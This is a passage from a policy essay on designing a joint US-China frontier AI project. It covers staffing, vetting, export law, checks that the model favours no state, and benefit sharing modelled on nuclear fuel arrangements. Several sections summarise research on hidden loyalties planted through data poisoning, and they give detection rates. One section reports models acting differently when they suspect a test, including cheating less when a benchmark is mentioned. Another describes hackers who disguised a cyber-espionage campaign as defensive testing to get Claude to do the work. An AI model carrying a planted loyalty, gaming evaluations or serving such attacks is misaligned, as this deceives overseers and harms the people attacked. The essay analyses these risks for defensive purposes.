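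| Arrangement | Fear it eases | Fear it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Career staff | That governments will instruct or recall their nationals | That a government will have nobody inside who reports to it |
| Secondment | The rival's fear of having no trusted witness | That staff will take secrets back to the government that sent them |
| National quotas | That one nationality will run everything | That the rival will have guaranteed places for spies |
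| Mixed-nationality pairs | That one state will act or copy in secret | That either side will stop work by withdrawing its people |
| Compartments | That one person will see enough to copy the project | The rival's fear that the important work is in a room it can't enter |
| A clearance board run by the project | The rival's fear of biased vetting | That the board will admit someone a member suspects |
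| Limits on later employment | That staff will take methods to a national programme | The rival's fear of losing its experts if the project collapses |

Career staff are better suited to running the project, and seconded staff to monitoring it. Hammarskjöld welcomed a reasonable number of secondments but warned that the UN might no longer function as an international body if secondees made up more than about a third of its staff. People who depend on a government for their next job will find it hard to put that government's interests aside. This matters less for observers who openly report to their governments, provided they can't change anything in the project.

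Quotas need to cover particular posts, because under a simple headcount the strongest member could fill the translation and accounts departments with foreigners and keep the cluster administrators for itself. Nationality is also an awkward measure in AI. MacroPolo, an American think tank, classed researchers by the country of their first degree and found that in 2022 slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from China than from the United States. Beijing would hardly count a Chinese researcher who had spent fifteen years in California as its representative, and American security officers might still refuse to clear that person.

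Mixed pairs, with one engineer from each rival state, are the most promising arrangement for sensitive acts such as loading the weights, changing the training code or opening a server. One state could then cheat only by also recruiting the other side's engineer. The rule has to require mixing explicitly. If a project with 60 American, 20 Chinese and 20 other engineers picked pairs at random, 36% of the pairs would be entirely American and only 24% would have one American and one Chinese member. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes a staff of about five, so staffing ten posts with mixed pairs would take about 50 engineers from each country.

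Rivals have worked side by side before. American, British, French and Soviet officers ran air traffic control for Berlin from a single office throughout the Cold War. But they shared a strong interest in avoiding collisions, and the office held little worth stealing.

Compartments divide the work so that each person sees only a part. Hausenloy and colleagues want them for MAGIC, along with monitoring of the scientists' private lives. They cite the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 people working on it at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The US military hid the project's nature from the public from 1942 to 1946, but Fuchs and others kept Moscow informed. A rival can accept compartments only if some of its own people can enter all of them. One compromise would be to let a few inspectors go everywhere without taking part in the work, while engineers stayed within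 their own areas.

A board run by the project could assess whether an applicant would secretly serve any state, a more useful test than the one national vetting applies, but it would struggle to find out. Hammarskjöld admitted that the UN could not have investigators comparable to those of governments and had to ask governments for information. The Chinese government would hold most of the files on a Chinese applicant and would be very unlikely to disclose that the applicant worked for its intelligence service. Other member states could submit their own evidence, the applicant should be able to respond to it, and the board would decide.

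Vetting will also miss some people. If the rival sends 200 engineers, four of whom are spies, and the board catches three, the remaining spy may be enough to copy a model. The project would still need staff to work in pairs and monitoring inside the building. The board is useful mainly because it makes exclusion harder to abuse.

Limits on later employment work partly because methods go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months or so, an engineer who stays out of AI for two years will return with methods that need roughly eight times as much compute as the latest ones. MAGIC's scientists would accept such limits by contract and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. But a contract is little use if the engineer's home government wants the secrets and controls the courts. The project could hold back part of each person's pay until the two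 years were over, though a government could easily reimburse them.

### Laws that reach individual employees

Even if the members agreed on all this, American law would restrict what staff could share with each other. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An American engineer who explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague may therefore need the same licence as a company that sends the design to Beijing. US permanent residents and published research are exempt, but a frontier project's most valuable methods would not be published. The June 2026 order, which covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, showed how quickly the government can extend such controls to using a model.

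A treaty could require the United States to exempt the project's staff. American rules already have an exception for some exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but officials can withdraw an exemption granted by regulation. The mixed-pair rule would help, because if Washington locked out the Chinese member of each pair, the American member could not lawfully continue alone.

China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist intelligence work, which would be a problem wherever the project was based. Beijing could promise to exempt the project's staff, but the other members couldn't verify that it had kept the promise. American law puts no comparable general duty on citizens, but a government may not need one to use an international body for spying. The United States used UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body in Iraq, to gather intelligence on the Iraqi government.

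China might also be reluctant to let its best people join. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, restricts foreign travel by people in secret posts, including for a time after they leave those posts. Beijing could be least willing to send the engineers who are best able to detect cheating by the other side.

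Even senior international officials are not protected from their own governments. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese official, was president of Interpol, the international police organisation, when he disappeared on a trip home in September 2018. Interpol soon received his resignation, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to more than thirteen years in prison for bribery. Whether or not he was guilty, other Chinese nationals in international posts would have understood that their government could end their careers on any visit home.

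### When AI agents do most of the work

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. A joint project would therefore need fewer people with access to its secrets. If the rival sent 20 engineers instead of 200, and the earlier rates held, the expected number of undetected spies would fall from one to 0.1. The reduction would probably be smaller, because an intelligence service would concentrate on the few remaining posts, but 20 people are easier to vet and supervise than 200.

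Each of those people would have far more power, because someone who writes the agents' instructions or sets their permissions can direct thousands of copies at once. Changing a single instruction might achieve what once required an entire department to cooperate.

Automation also reduces the number of people who would see an improper order. Suppose each person who sees one has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people see it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%, but if five people see it, the chance is only 41%. As AI agents take over the work, it therefore becomes harder to provide Brundage's safeguard that nobody should be able to move the weights without many people being involved.

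Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests protections for an American government project that a joint project could adapt. A board would set firm limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, and oversight would increase as those systems sped up the work. Technical staff could raise concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. In a joint project, such complaints should go to every member at once, so that no single government could suppress them.

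If AI agents did the programming, the mixed pairs of Chinese and American engineers would also need a different job. A pair should be present whenever anyone changes the agents' instructions, their permissions or the software that monitors them. One advantage of agents over human staff is that the project can record everything they read, write and run, and give both sides a copy.

However, those records would contain the project's training methods, so the rival's monitors would learn more than any ordinary engineer would. The members could have another AI model read the records and show people only the suspicious passages, but then the rival would have to trust that model.

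## Checking that the model serves no single state

Even if a rival had a veto, half the data centres and its own engineers on site, it would still depend on the model. Every member would use the model, perhaps to write software for ministries, assess military threats and do most of the project's research. If the model favoured one state in that work, that state would control much of the project without needing votes or physical access to the data centres.

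A model can be partial in three ways. Open bias appears in ordinary answers, for example when a description of Taiwan follows one government's position. Written loyalty comes from the model's governing document, often called a constitution or model spec, in which developers set out how the model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Hidden loyalty is a trained tendency to help one state or person in certain circumstances, which ordinary tests don't reveal. A ministry can discount only the partiality it knows about, which leaves it exposed to hidden loyalty.

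### Who decides what a neutral answer is

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 American, French and Chinese models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed every one. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but one in English, which Ko takes as a sign that Chinese developers aim propaganda at foreigners. The evidence for this is thin, because with so few questions chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in eight, and the gap for the other two models Ko cites was a single question.

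Ko also counts 15 of the 17 models as biased by language. But Qwen3 Max and Meta's Llama 3.3 each got the same result in both languages on every question, so at most 13 can have differed.

The marking scheme is a bigger problem. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature, and an answer passes only if it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. An answer fails if it contains certain phrases, including "One China principle", so, read literally, the scheme would fail a model for neutrally reporting Beijing's position. Beijing would reverse most of these marks and would see GPT-5.2's perfect score as proof of American bias.

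The two governments could more easily agree to test for consistency. They could require the model to report each side's claim, attribute it, and give the same answer in every language. Ko cites research from Johns Hopkins University in which questions about border disputes drew answers that favoured India in Hindi and China in Chinese. If each government tested such a model only in its own language, both might be satisfied with it.

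### The governing document

Forethought's draft treaty would constrain the governing document so that the AI could not be "loyal to any single country or any single person". Changing those constraints would count as a major decision.

Even neutral wording in the document can make the model loyal to one state. An instruction to obey the operator favours whoever runs the data centre, and an instruction to follow applicable law lets the host's legislature change how the model behaves. A rival's lawyers would want to know whose instruction prevails when members disagree, and whether the model should stop until the members settle the matter. They would also need to see the standing instructions that operators add to each conversation, because these can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights.

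A document that favors no single state would prove that the project has declared no loyalty to one, and the rival could later hold the project to it. But it would not show whether the project had followed the document in training.

### The training data

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied hidden loyalty by planting it in three small versions of the Chinese model Qwen-2.5. They trained the models further to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

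Screening the training data was the most successful defence. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random samples for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples given the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three samples given the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But if a state poisoned one document in a million, 100 samples would almost certainly contain none of them, and the rival would have to screen everything.

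Inspectors who test every batch of training data separately could pass them all and still miss a hidden tendency that the mixture would create in the model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create such a tendency once developers add clean data. The experiments used small models, but the finding is a good reason to inspect the whole mixture.

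If the project trained its model on another model's answers, the inspectors would have to examine the other model too. Ko cites evidence that the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to models trained on its output.

A clean result would mean that the inspectors had found no recognisable attempt to plant a loyalty in the data they saw. They would still need to know that the project had trained the model only on that data.

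### The record of the training run

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this, and later that year he developed it further with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud. While training the model, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and lists the data used between copies. It immediately gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each copy and each batch of data, a short number that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The verifier later picks some intervals at random, loads the saved weights, repeats the training on the listed data and compares the result with the next saved copy. The verifier has to allow a small margin of difference because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run.

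Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals. If the developer cheated in 100 of them, repeating 29 intervals would catch the cheating about 95% of the time, using roughly 3% of the original computation. If the developer cheated in only one, repeating 29 would catch it 2.9% of the time, and the verifier would have to repeat 950 to reach 95%. Cheating in one interval may be enough to do harm, since Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents planted a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

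The verifier could check a sample of the early training and repeat all of the later stages that shape the model's behaviour. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty in their model during those later stages. Some of these stages are awkward to repeat because the model learns from its own varied attempts at a task, so the record would have to include every attempt.

If the developer could not cheat within the margin allowed for rounding, a clean result would prove that the listed data and program had produced the weights in the intervals checked. That would be valuable because the developer could no longer show inspectors one set of data and train on another. However, a clean result would not prove that the listed data was harmless.

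Most other proposals for monitoring training aren't designed to check whether a model favours one state. Under the US-China agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, authorities would approve and monitor training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. They would first establish whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. A government could pass those checks without cheating and still train a model that secretly favoured it.

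### The finished weights

Nobody can find a loyalty by reading a model's weights, but researchers can run the model and study its internal activity, which sometimes reveals things that its answers don't. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier exercise in which this kind of analysis found a hidden objective that direct questioning never uncovered under realistic conditions. In another study, simple detectors identified models with planted triggers. Lamerton and Roger did not try these methods on their own models, and it is unclear whether the detectors would work on a model trained to evade them.

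A clean result would mean that the available tools had found none of the patterns they can detect. Inspectors could also fingerprint the weights and later confirm that the project was running the model they had examined.

### Behaviour under test

Lamerton and Roger also tried five ways of questioning their models. When the testers did not know which politician the model favoured, none of the methods worked, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician, the best result was five revealing answers out of 30 (17%).

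That is more encouraging than it sounds, because a tester needs only one revealing answer. A rival in an AI project would begin with a short list of suspects, headed by the strongest member and the host, but would still have to guess the circumstances in which the loyalty shows. Testing 1,000 possibilities 20 times each would take 20,000 conversations per suspect. A government could afford that, but the right circumstances might not be among the 1,000. In models trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, no method got more than one revealing answer in 30, and a great power would probably hide a loyalty better than two researchers did.

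A model that nobody has tampered with can also appear loyal to a state. With the most leading prompts, an unmodified version of the smallest model produced behaviour that looked loyal in 70% of automated audits. Inspectors would therefore need to repeat each test with the countries swapped and look for a difference.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

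The evidence is less clear on whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested. Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the older Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little idea of how the choices changed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which the related model Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Its predecessor's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

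This weakens the assurance a rival could take from good behaviour in a test, though it is not evidence of loyalty to a state. The concern is greater because Anthropic, in its governing document, asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Tests built from the members' real work would be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but a clean result would still show only that the model had behaved well in the situations the inspectors tried.

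### How far a clean result should move a rival

Suppose a rival puts the chance that the model is secretly loyal to another state at 0.20, and ignores every other route to capture. If an inspection would catch such a loyalty with probability d and never raises a false alarm, the rival's estimate after a clean result should be

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8)

| Chance that inspection would catch the loyalty (d) | Rival's estimate after a clean result |
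|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.149 |
| 50% | 0.111 |
| 90% | 0.024 |

A fairly poor inspection would bring the estimate just under the 0.15 the rival would accept in the original acceptance test. If the rival feared capture enough to accept only 0.03, the inspection would have to catch about 88% of loyalties. These figures are invented, and the real value of d is unknown. Researchers can measure how often they find loyalties they planted themselves, but that rate may be a poor guide to how often they would find one designed by an intelligence service.

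### Inspection can give the model away

The access that would most reassure a rival would also be the most useful for stealing the technology. The governing document contains few secrets, but the rival could learn how to build a similar model from the training data and the record of the run. Access to the weights might let it copy the model, and copying saved China nearly 24 months in the earlier example. Even test answers have some value, because the rival could train its own model on them. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their agreement, even though it would halt frontier training and so leave fewer new secrets to steal.

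Washington would therefore have good reason to refuse the access that Beijing most needed, and Beijing would have the same reason if it hosted the project. The problem is worst for a rival that tolerates the project from outside. It has no engineers on the project, so it needs inspection more than a member does, and the members have less reason to grant it.

One solution is a joint inspection room, guarded by both sides, where the project would load the weights onto machines with no outside connection. Inspectors could bring in their own test programs and investigate anything odd, but could take out only a short report that both sides had read. This would make the weights hard to steal, but would do less to protect a training method, which an inspector might remember.

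Equipment that both sides build would reveal less. Britain and Norway began working on similar equipment for nuclear disarmament in 2007. Their device measured radiation from a sealed container and showed only a green or red light, so an inspector could confirm that the container held the declared kind of plutonium without learning the warhead's design. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. One remedy is to build several devices, let the inspector choose which to use, and let both sides take apart one of the others.

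An AI version of the device could hold the weights and the rival's secret test questions, and report only pass or fail. A million such results would carry a million bits, far too few for the rival to copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights, which contains eight trillion bits. But while physicists can recognise plutonium by its radiation, no one knows of an equivalent sign of hidden loyalty. The device could run only the tests its designers had thought of.

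Separate inspection teams would let each government use its own methods and reach its own conclusion without having to trust a rival's report. Scher and colleagues similarly want the United States and China to verify compliance independently. However, every team would need deep access, which increases the risk of a leak, and a team could invent a suspicious result to stall the project. The charter could require a team that reported such a result to reproduce it in front of the other side. Each team would also need AI tools to screen so much data, and a rival that had closed its own frontier programme to join might have only older models or the model it was inspecting.

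For now, the joint room looks the most useful of the three because inspectors are still working out what to look for. Separate teams could design the tests they run there, and jointly built equipment could take over the routine ones. Inspections would also have to continue after release, since an update could introduce a loyalty that was absent when the inspectors approved the model. If each inspection took a month and the project updated its model every six weeks, members would spend most of their time using either an outdated version or one the rival had not checked.

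## Who may use the models and receive the benefits

Even an impartial model is worth little to a rival that can't use it. A project has to decide who receives its profits, who may query its models and who may hold copies of them. A rival that closes its own programme in exchange for these benefits will want to know how quickly the other members could withdraw them.

### Five levels of access

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. A project that has closed its members' own frontier programmes would mostly share money and access, and the level of access can vary.

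| What the recipient gets | How the project could withdraw it | What becomes harder to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A share of profits | Stop the next payment | Very little |
| Use through an interface | Close the account within hours | Harmful requests disguised as harmless ones |
| A sealed copy on national machines | Refuse to renew the copy's operating licence | Misuse that the project can't see, and theft of the weights |
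| The right to modify that copy | The same, but the recipient keeps its training data for use on another model | Removal of the safeguards |
| The full weights | It can't | Any use, by anyone to whom the recipient passes a copy |

Money is the most flexible benefit, because a country can spend it on anything, but it is also the easiest to promise and not deliver. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. OpenAI capped its investors' returns so that any excess would go to a non-profit, then dropped the cap in 2025 as it sought more investment.

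With an interface, the model stays on the project's machines and users send it requests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude from the June 2026 cut-off of foreign users that a producing state can end such access in days, even for allies. But an interface lets the provider watch for misuse. In 2025, hackers told Anthropic's Claude that it was doing defensive security tests, and used it for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign that September. However, the provider can also read honest customers' requests, so a rival's defence ministry would be very unlikely to send its plans to a data centre in the United States.

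Running a copy of the model on each country's own machines would solve that problem. Belfield considers both arrangements for an allied project. Users could all connect to a central interface, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each participating state, which would run it and sell access there. The licensed organisations could also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples.

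Fine-tuning can be dangerous even if the recipient never holds the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of an openly released model for less than $200, and another that removed a closed model's protections through the developer's fine-tuning service. But a rival would have a legitimate reason to want the right to fine-tune, because it could correct a bias it had found in the model.

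Sharing the full weights would give the rival the most independence. It could run the model without permission and inspect it for as long as it liked. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists such outside scrutiny and the diffusion of power among the benefits of open release. But nobody can reverse a release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the risks then spread across borders and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

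Moonshot scheduled the weights of its Kimi K3 model for release in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers found that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. K3's safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Given such risks, a project with even better models would be reluctant to publish them, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose open release more strongly as models become more dangerous.

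### Three ways to share nuclear fuel

Governments have faced a similar choice over enriched uranium, because the same plants can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. In a Washington Institute analysis, Nephew and Clawson sort the many proposals for sharing enrichment with Iran into three models.

In the financial model, a country buys a stake in a plant located elsewhere and receives fuel, but it may never see the technology. The AI equivalent is for a country to own equity in a project and use its models through an interface.

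Under split production, each partner does part of the work. One might convert the uranium, another enrich it and another make the fuel. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* mentions a version in which Iran would build the centrifuges and a neutral country would house them. An AI project could similarly divide chip supply, training and operation among its members. Any partner could then halt the work, which is a safeguard as long as they need one another. Nuclear partners continue to need one another because reactors regularly need new fuel. But a finished AI model keeps working without the partners who helped train it, so they have leverage only while its holder needs a better one.

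Under the black-box arrangement that Thomson and Forden proposed for Iran, the recipient hosts an enrichment plant whose technology it can't see. Urenco runs a plant in the United States on these terms, so at least one great power has accepted them. A sealed copy of an AI model in a Chinese data centre would be similar. China would control the building and the electricity supply, so its access would be harder to cut off, while the project would rely on the seals to protect the weights.

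### Iran and Eurodif

Iran tried the financial model with Eurodif, which France and several European partners founded in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in southern France. Iran soon took over Sweden's 10% share. According to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran held this share indirectly, by owning 40% of Sofidif, a company that owned 25% of Eurodif.

The shah's government lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of its output. It paid another $180 million for future enrichment in 1977, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. These payments gave Iran very little control. The plant was governed by French law alone, whereas Urenco operates under an agreement between three governments. Only France had access to the technology, so the other partners could find it hard to judge even a proposed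 investment.

The plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. Iran then cancelled the contract and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at the time. Iran wanted its loan back, while French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. Two of these companies persuaded a Paris court to freeze about nine billion francs that France owed Iran, according to the law report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. An appeals court ruled in 1982 that sovereign immunity protected the money, but France's highest court overturned that ruling in 1984.

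The dispute then became linked to terrorism. France announced a settlement on 29 October 1986, and its officials hoped that Iran would help to free French hostages in Lebanon (The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*). In November Iran's news agency reported a first payment of $330 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Nephew and Clawson write that France decided to repay a week after the murder of Georges Besse, a former head of Eurodif, but France announced the settlement almost three weeks before he died.

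The rest took five more years. In July 1991 the two foreign ministers were about to sign a final agreement when Iran asked for enriched uranium as well. French newspapers reported that France refused, noting that Iran had no working nuclear power station (the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*). The settlement at the end of that year brought the total repaid to Iran to $1.6 billion, including interest. American prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so this was worth much less than the original loan. Iran kept its indirect stake in Eurodif, but France said the fuel contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any uranium to Iran.

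Iranian officials say that France withheld the fuel under American pressure, and they still cite the case as a reason not to depend on foreign suppliers. Their account omits Iran's own cancellation and suits a government that apparently wants to keep the option of building a bomb. Even so, a rival considering an AI project would notice that Iran remained a shareholder and couldn't get the product. France could eventually repay the money with interest, but nothing could make up for a country's seventeen years without access to advanced AI.

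### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tried to reassure countries that fear being cut off from nuclear fuel by keeping its own reserve of low-enriched uranium. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million towards it in 2006, on condition that others gave $100 million. The reserve opened in 2019 at a metals plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and holds 90 tonnes, about enough for one full load of a large reactor.

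The IAEA owns the uranium. Rauf (2015) describes the host agreement, under which Kazakhstan leases the building to the agency for one euro a year and is responsible for guarding it. The plant's staff may enter without the agency's permission only in an emergency. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency needed a way to get the fuel out. Russia agreed to let shipments cross its territory without interference or tax, and the agency also has a transit agreement with China.

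Some supplier states wanted to approve each release of uranium they had sold to the bank. The agency's secretariat objected, because a supplier could then have blocked the deliveries the bank was supposed to guarantee.

The IAEA will release fuel only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted a power station's supply and the country can't get fuel any other way. The country must have accepted full IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules that check for military use. The agency must have found no diversion of declared material in its latest report, and its board must not be considering any safeguards issue involving the country. The Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria. The country then pays to restock the fuel bank and promises not to enrich the fuel further or use it for any military purpose.

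None of this persuaded Iran to stop enriching. The board has censured Iran over safeguards several times since the bank opened, so Iran would probably have failed the test when it most needed fuel. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, foresaw that Iran might not regard the agency as impartial, though he thought a majority of the board's 35 members could reject a false accusation. One load of fuel would also have been a poor substitute for an enrichment programme. And no fuel guarantee can satisfy a government that wants enrichment for prestige or for the ability to build a weapon.

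World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reported a more basic objection from John Ritch, who then headed the nuclear industry's trade association. He said nobody had explained why governments that had denied fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA. Holding the fuel in advance partly answers him, since the governments would have to stop a delivery instead of agreeing to make one. But this has never been tested. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that, according to the bank's host plant, no country had yet asked for fuel.

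Critics have also found the conditions too lax. Carnegie Endowment (2009) called the test for diversion insufficient. The test covers only declared material, so a country with a secret plant might pass. An AI project would face similar criticism from both sides, with China calling its conditions a pretext for exclusion and the United States calling them too weak to detect hidden training.

### Who is in good standing

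Forethought's Intelsat for AGI offers countries in good standing some equity, access to models through an interface, trade in products made with AI, a fair share of "newly-valuable resources" and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. It has no equivalent of the fuel bank.

The equity is modest for a large country. China's share of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would be about 1% of the project. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, China would get about $10 billion, or $7 per person.

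The access could also be less valuable than Forethought's summary suggests. The summary describes it as "cheap", but the draft treaty offers only the right to buy access to models that the project has chosen to open. The project could comply by selling access only to an older model, at a high price.

The conditions for keeping these benefits would worry a rival more. A country loses its good standing if the members vote that it has trained a large model without permission or committed cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against members. Great powers routinely hack each other. Anthropic attributed the 2025 spying campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so the members could cite evidence to suspend China on the first day. The clause would not penalise an American cyber attack on China.

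The promise about sovereignty has a similar weakness. Its wording protects "any country", but the draft lists it among the benefits reserved for countries in good standing. Read literally, the draft would withdraw the promise from China just when relations had become bad enough for it to matter.

Forethought wants these incentives because they would discourage countries from racing, stealing weights or neglecting safety. The aim is fair, and countries without frontier programmes might find the terms attractive because they would give up very little. Dennis and colleagues observe that powerful states may value leverage that recipients regard as coercion. A rival would also expect the strongest member to use access to win over other governments, much as the United States and China already compete for members of their AI coalitions.

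### Making access hard to withdraw

As with the fuel bank, models could be stored outside the supplier's reach before any dispute begins. Uranium keeps for many years until a reactor uses it up. Use doesn't deplete a stored model, but it soon goes out of date, so the project would have to deposit each new version. The project could keep encrypted copies in a third country and issue one key each to itself, the rival and an outside arbiter. Opening a copy would take any two keys, so the project could not block access alone and the rival could not take the model alone.

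The arbiter would need clear rules. One precedent is Britain's "enrichment bond", which the IAEA's board approved in 2011. The supplier promises to permit exports whenever the agency certifies that the buyer has met its obligations. Harvey notes that no court could punish a supplier for breaking the promise, but a refusal after certification would look plainly political. An AI treaty could go further and continue access automatically unless the arbiter found a breach.

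According to the IAEA, the British text also makes an exception that lets the supplier require compliance with its own "published export licensing standards". An AI treaty should avoid this exception, because a government that can rewrite those standards keeps much of its power to cut off supply. The June 2026 order was an export licence requirement, so a similar exception could let Washington impose another one.

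A stored copy is also useless without chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each, it would take the full memory of 35 standard H100 chips just to hold them, and serving a whole country would take far more chips. The project could reserve part of its compute for the rival, but if those chips were in the United States, the reservation would be only another promise. The chips would have to be in the rival's own country or in a third country willing to keep them running under pressure.

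The acceptance test gives a rough idea of what this is worth. In the original example, a shared project was worth 10 to the rival. Suppose 8 of that comes from using the models, and the rival thinks it has a 50% chance of losing access even if nobody captures the project. The project is then worth 6 to the rival, and the highest chance of capture it will tolerate falls from 0.15 to about 0.11. A secure copy would restore the 10. It might also cut the rival's loss from capture from 90 to 60, because the rival would still have a recent model. With both changes, the highest tolerable chance of capture would rise to about 0.21.

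Washington would object that the same copy would make it easier for China to leave. China could join, wait for a good model to reach its data centres and then restart its own programme with that model's help. Sealed copies and expiring licences reduce this danger, but they restore some of the project's power to cut China off. The three-key deposit is a reasonable compromise, provided both sides trust the arbiter and the arbiter's host can resist pressure from either.

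### Military use

The hardest promise to believe is that members will not use the models against the rival. Nuclear suppliers demand similar promises from their buyers, with some success. Inspectors can weigh uranium and track it from plant to plant, and the accounts record the conditions on its use as it moves. The United States has generally treated the peaceful-use conditions on Urenco's uranium as barring its use in making tritium for American warheads, and has used other uranium instead.

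A model's answers don't show how they will be used. An engineer who asks a model to find weaknesses in a power grid's software may want to repair them or exploit them. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 took advantage of this ambiguity, and a member's intelligence service could do the same.

Written prohibitions on military use have a poor record. Meta's licence for its openly released Llama models banned most military uses, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool with Llama anyway. Within days Meta, an American company, announced an exception to the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

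Members might not want a ban on military use. Abecassis and colleagues warn that defence planners should not depend on a model whose licence could forbid such use, and they expect the partnership they propose to strengthen its members' armed forces. The United States would be unlikely to pay for more than half of a trillion-dollar project and then keep the results from the Pentagon.

The project could enforce a ban on military use by recording every request to its own machines and letting engineers from both sides read the records. But no defence ministry would send secret plans through a system that its rival could read. The ministry would use a national copy or an older model instead, so the ban would mainly restrict the users with the least to hide. Members would also gain military strength from permitted uses, such as designing better chips or running factories more cheaply.

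Equal access may therefore reassure a rival more than a ban. If every member received each model on the same day, none could prepare an attack with a model that the others lacked. The United States would still have roughly five to seven times as much compute as China, depending on the estimate, so it could run many more copies and search for weaknesses much faster. China would have to decide whether equal access made up for having far fewer chips.

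## The order in which the leading state gives up its advantage

A project that would be neutral when complete may heavily favour the leading state while the members are building it. The charter might promise a rival a veto, half the data centres, a share of the keys and equal access to every model, but none of these exists on the day the members sign it. The leading state still has its own chips, engineers and models, and turning them into a shared project could take years.

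Suppose the charter splits the data centres equally between the United States and China. The American half could open within weeks in existing buildings, while the Chinese half waited two years for chips and electricity. For those two years, the project would in practice operate only in the United States. If Washington withdrew before the Chinese half opened, it would keep all of the project's working data centres.

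### Who is exposed at each step

| Step | Who has more to lose | Why | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge | The leader | The rival can use the methods at home | No |
| Moving staff | Both | The leader's secrets and the rival's best engineers end up in the same building | People can go home, but they remember what they saw |
| Transferring weights | The leader | The rival may copy them | No |
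| Relocating compute | The rival until its site opens, then the leader | Whoever hosts working chips can keep them | Yes, slowly |
| Ending national programmes | The rival | It gives up its only alternative to the project | Yes, at a cost that grows every month |

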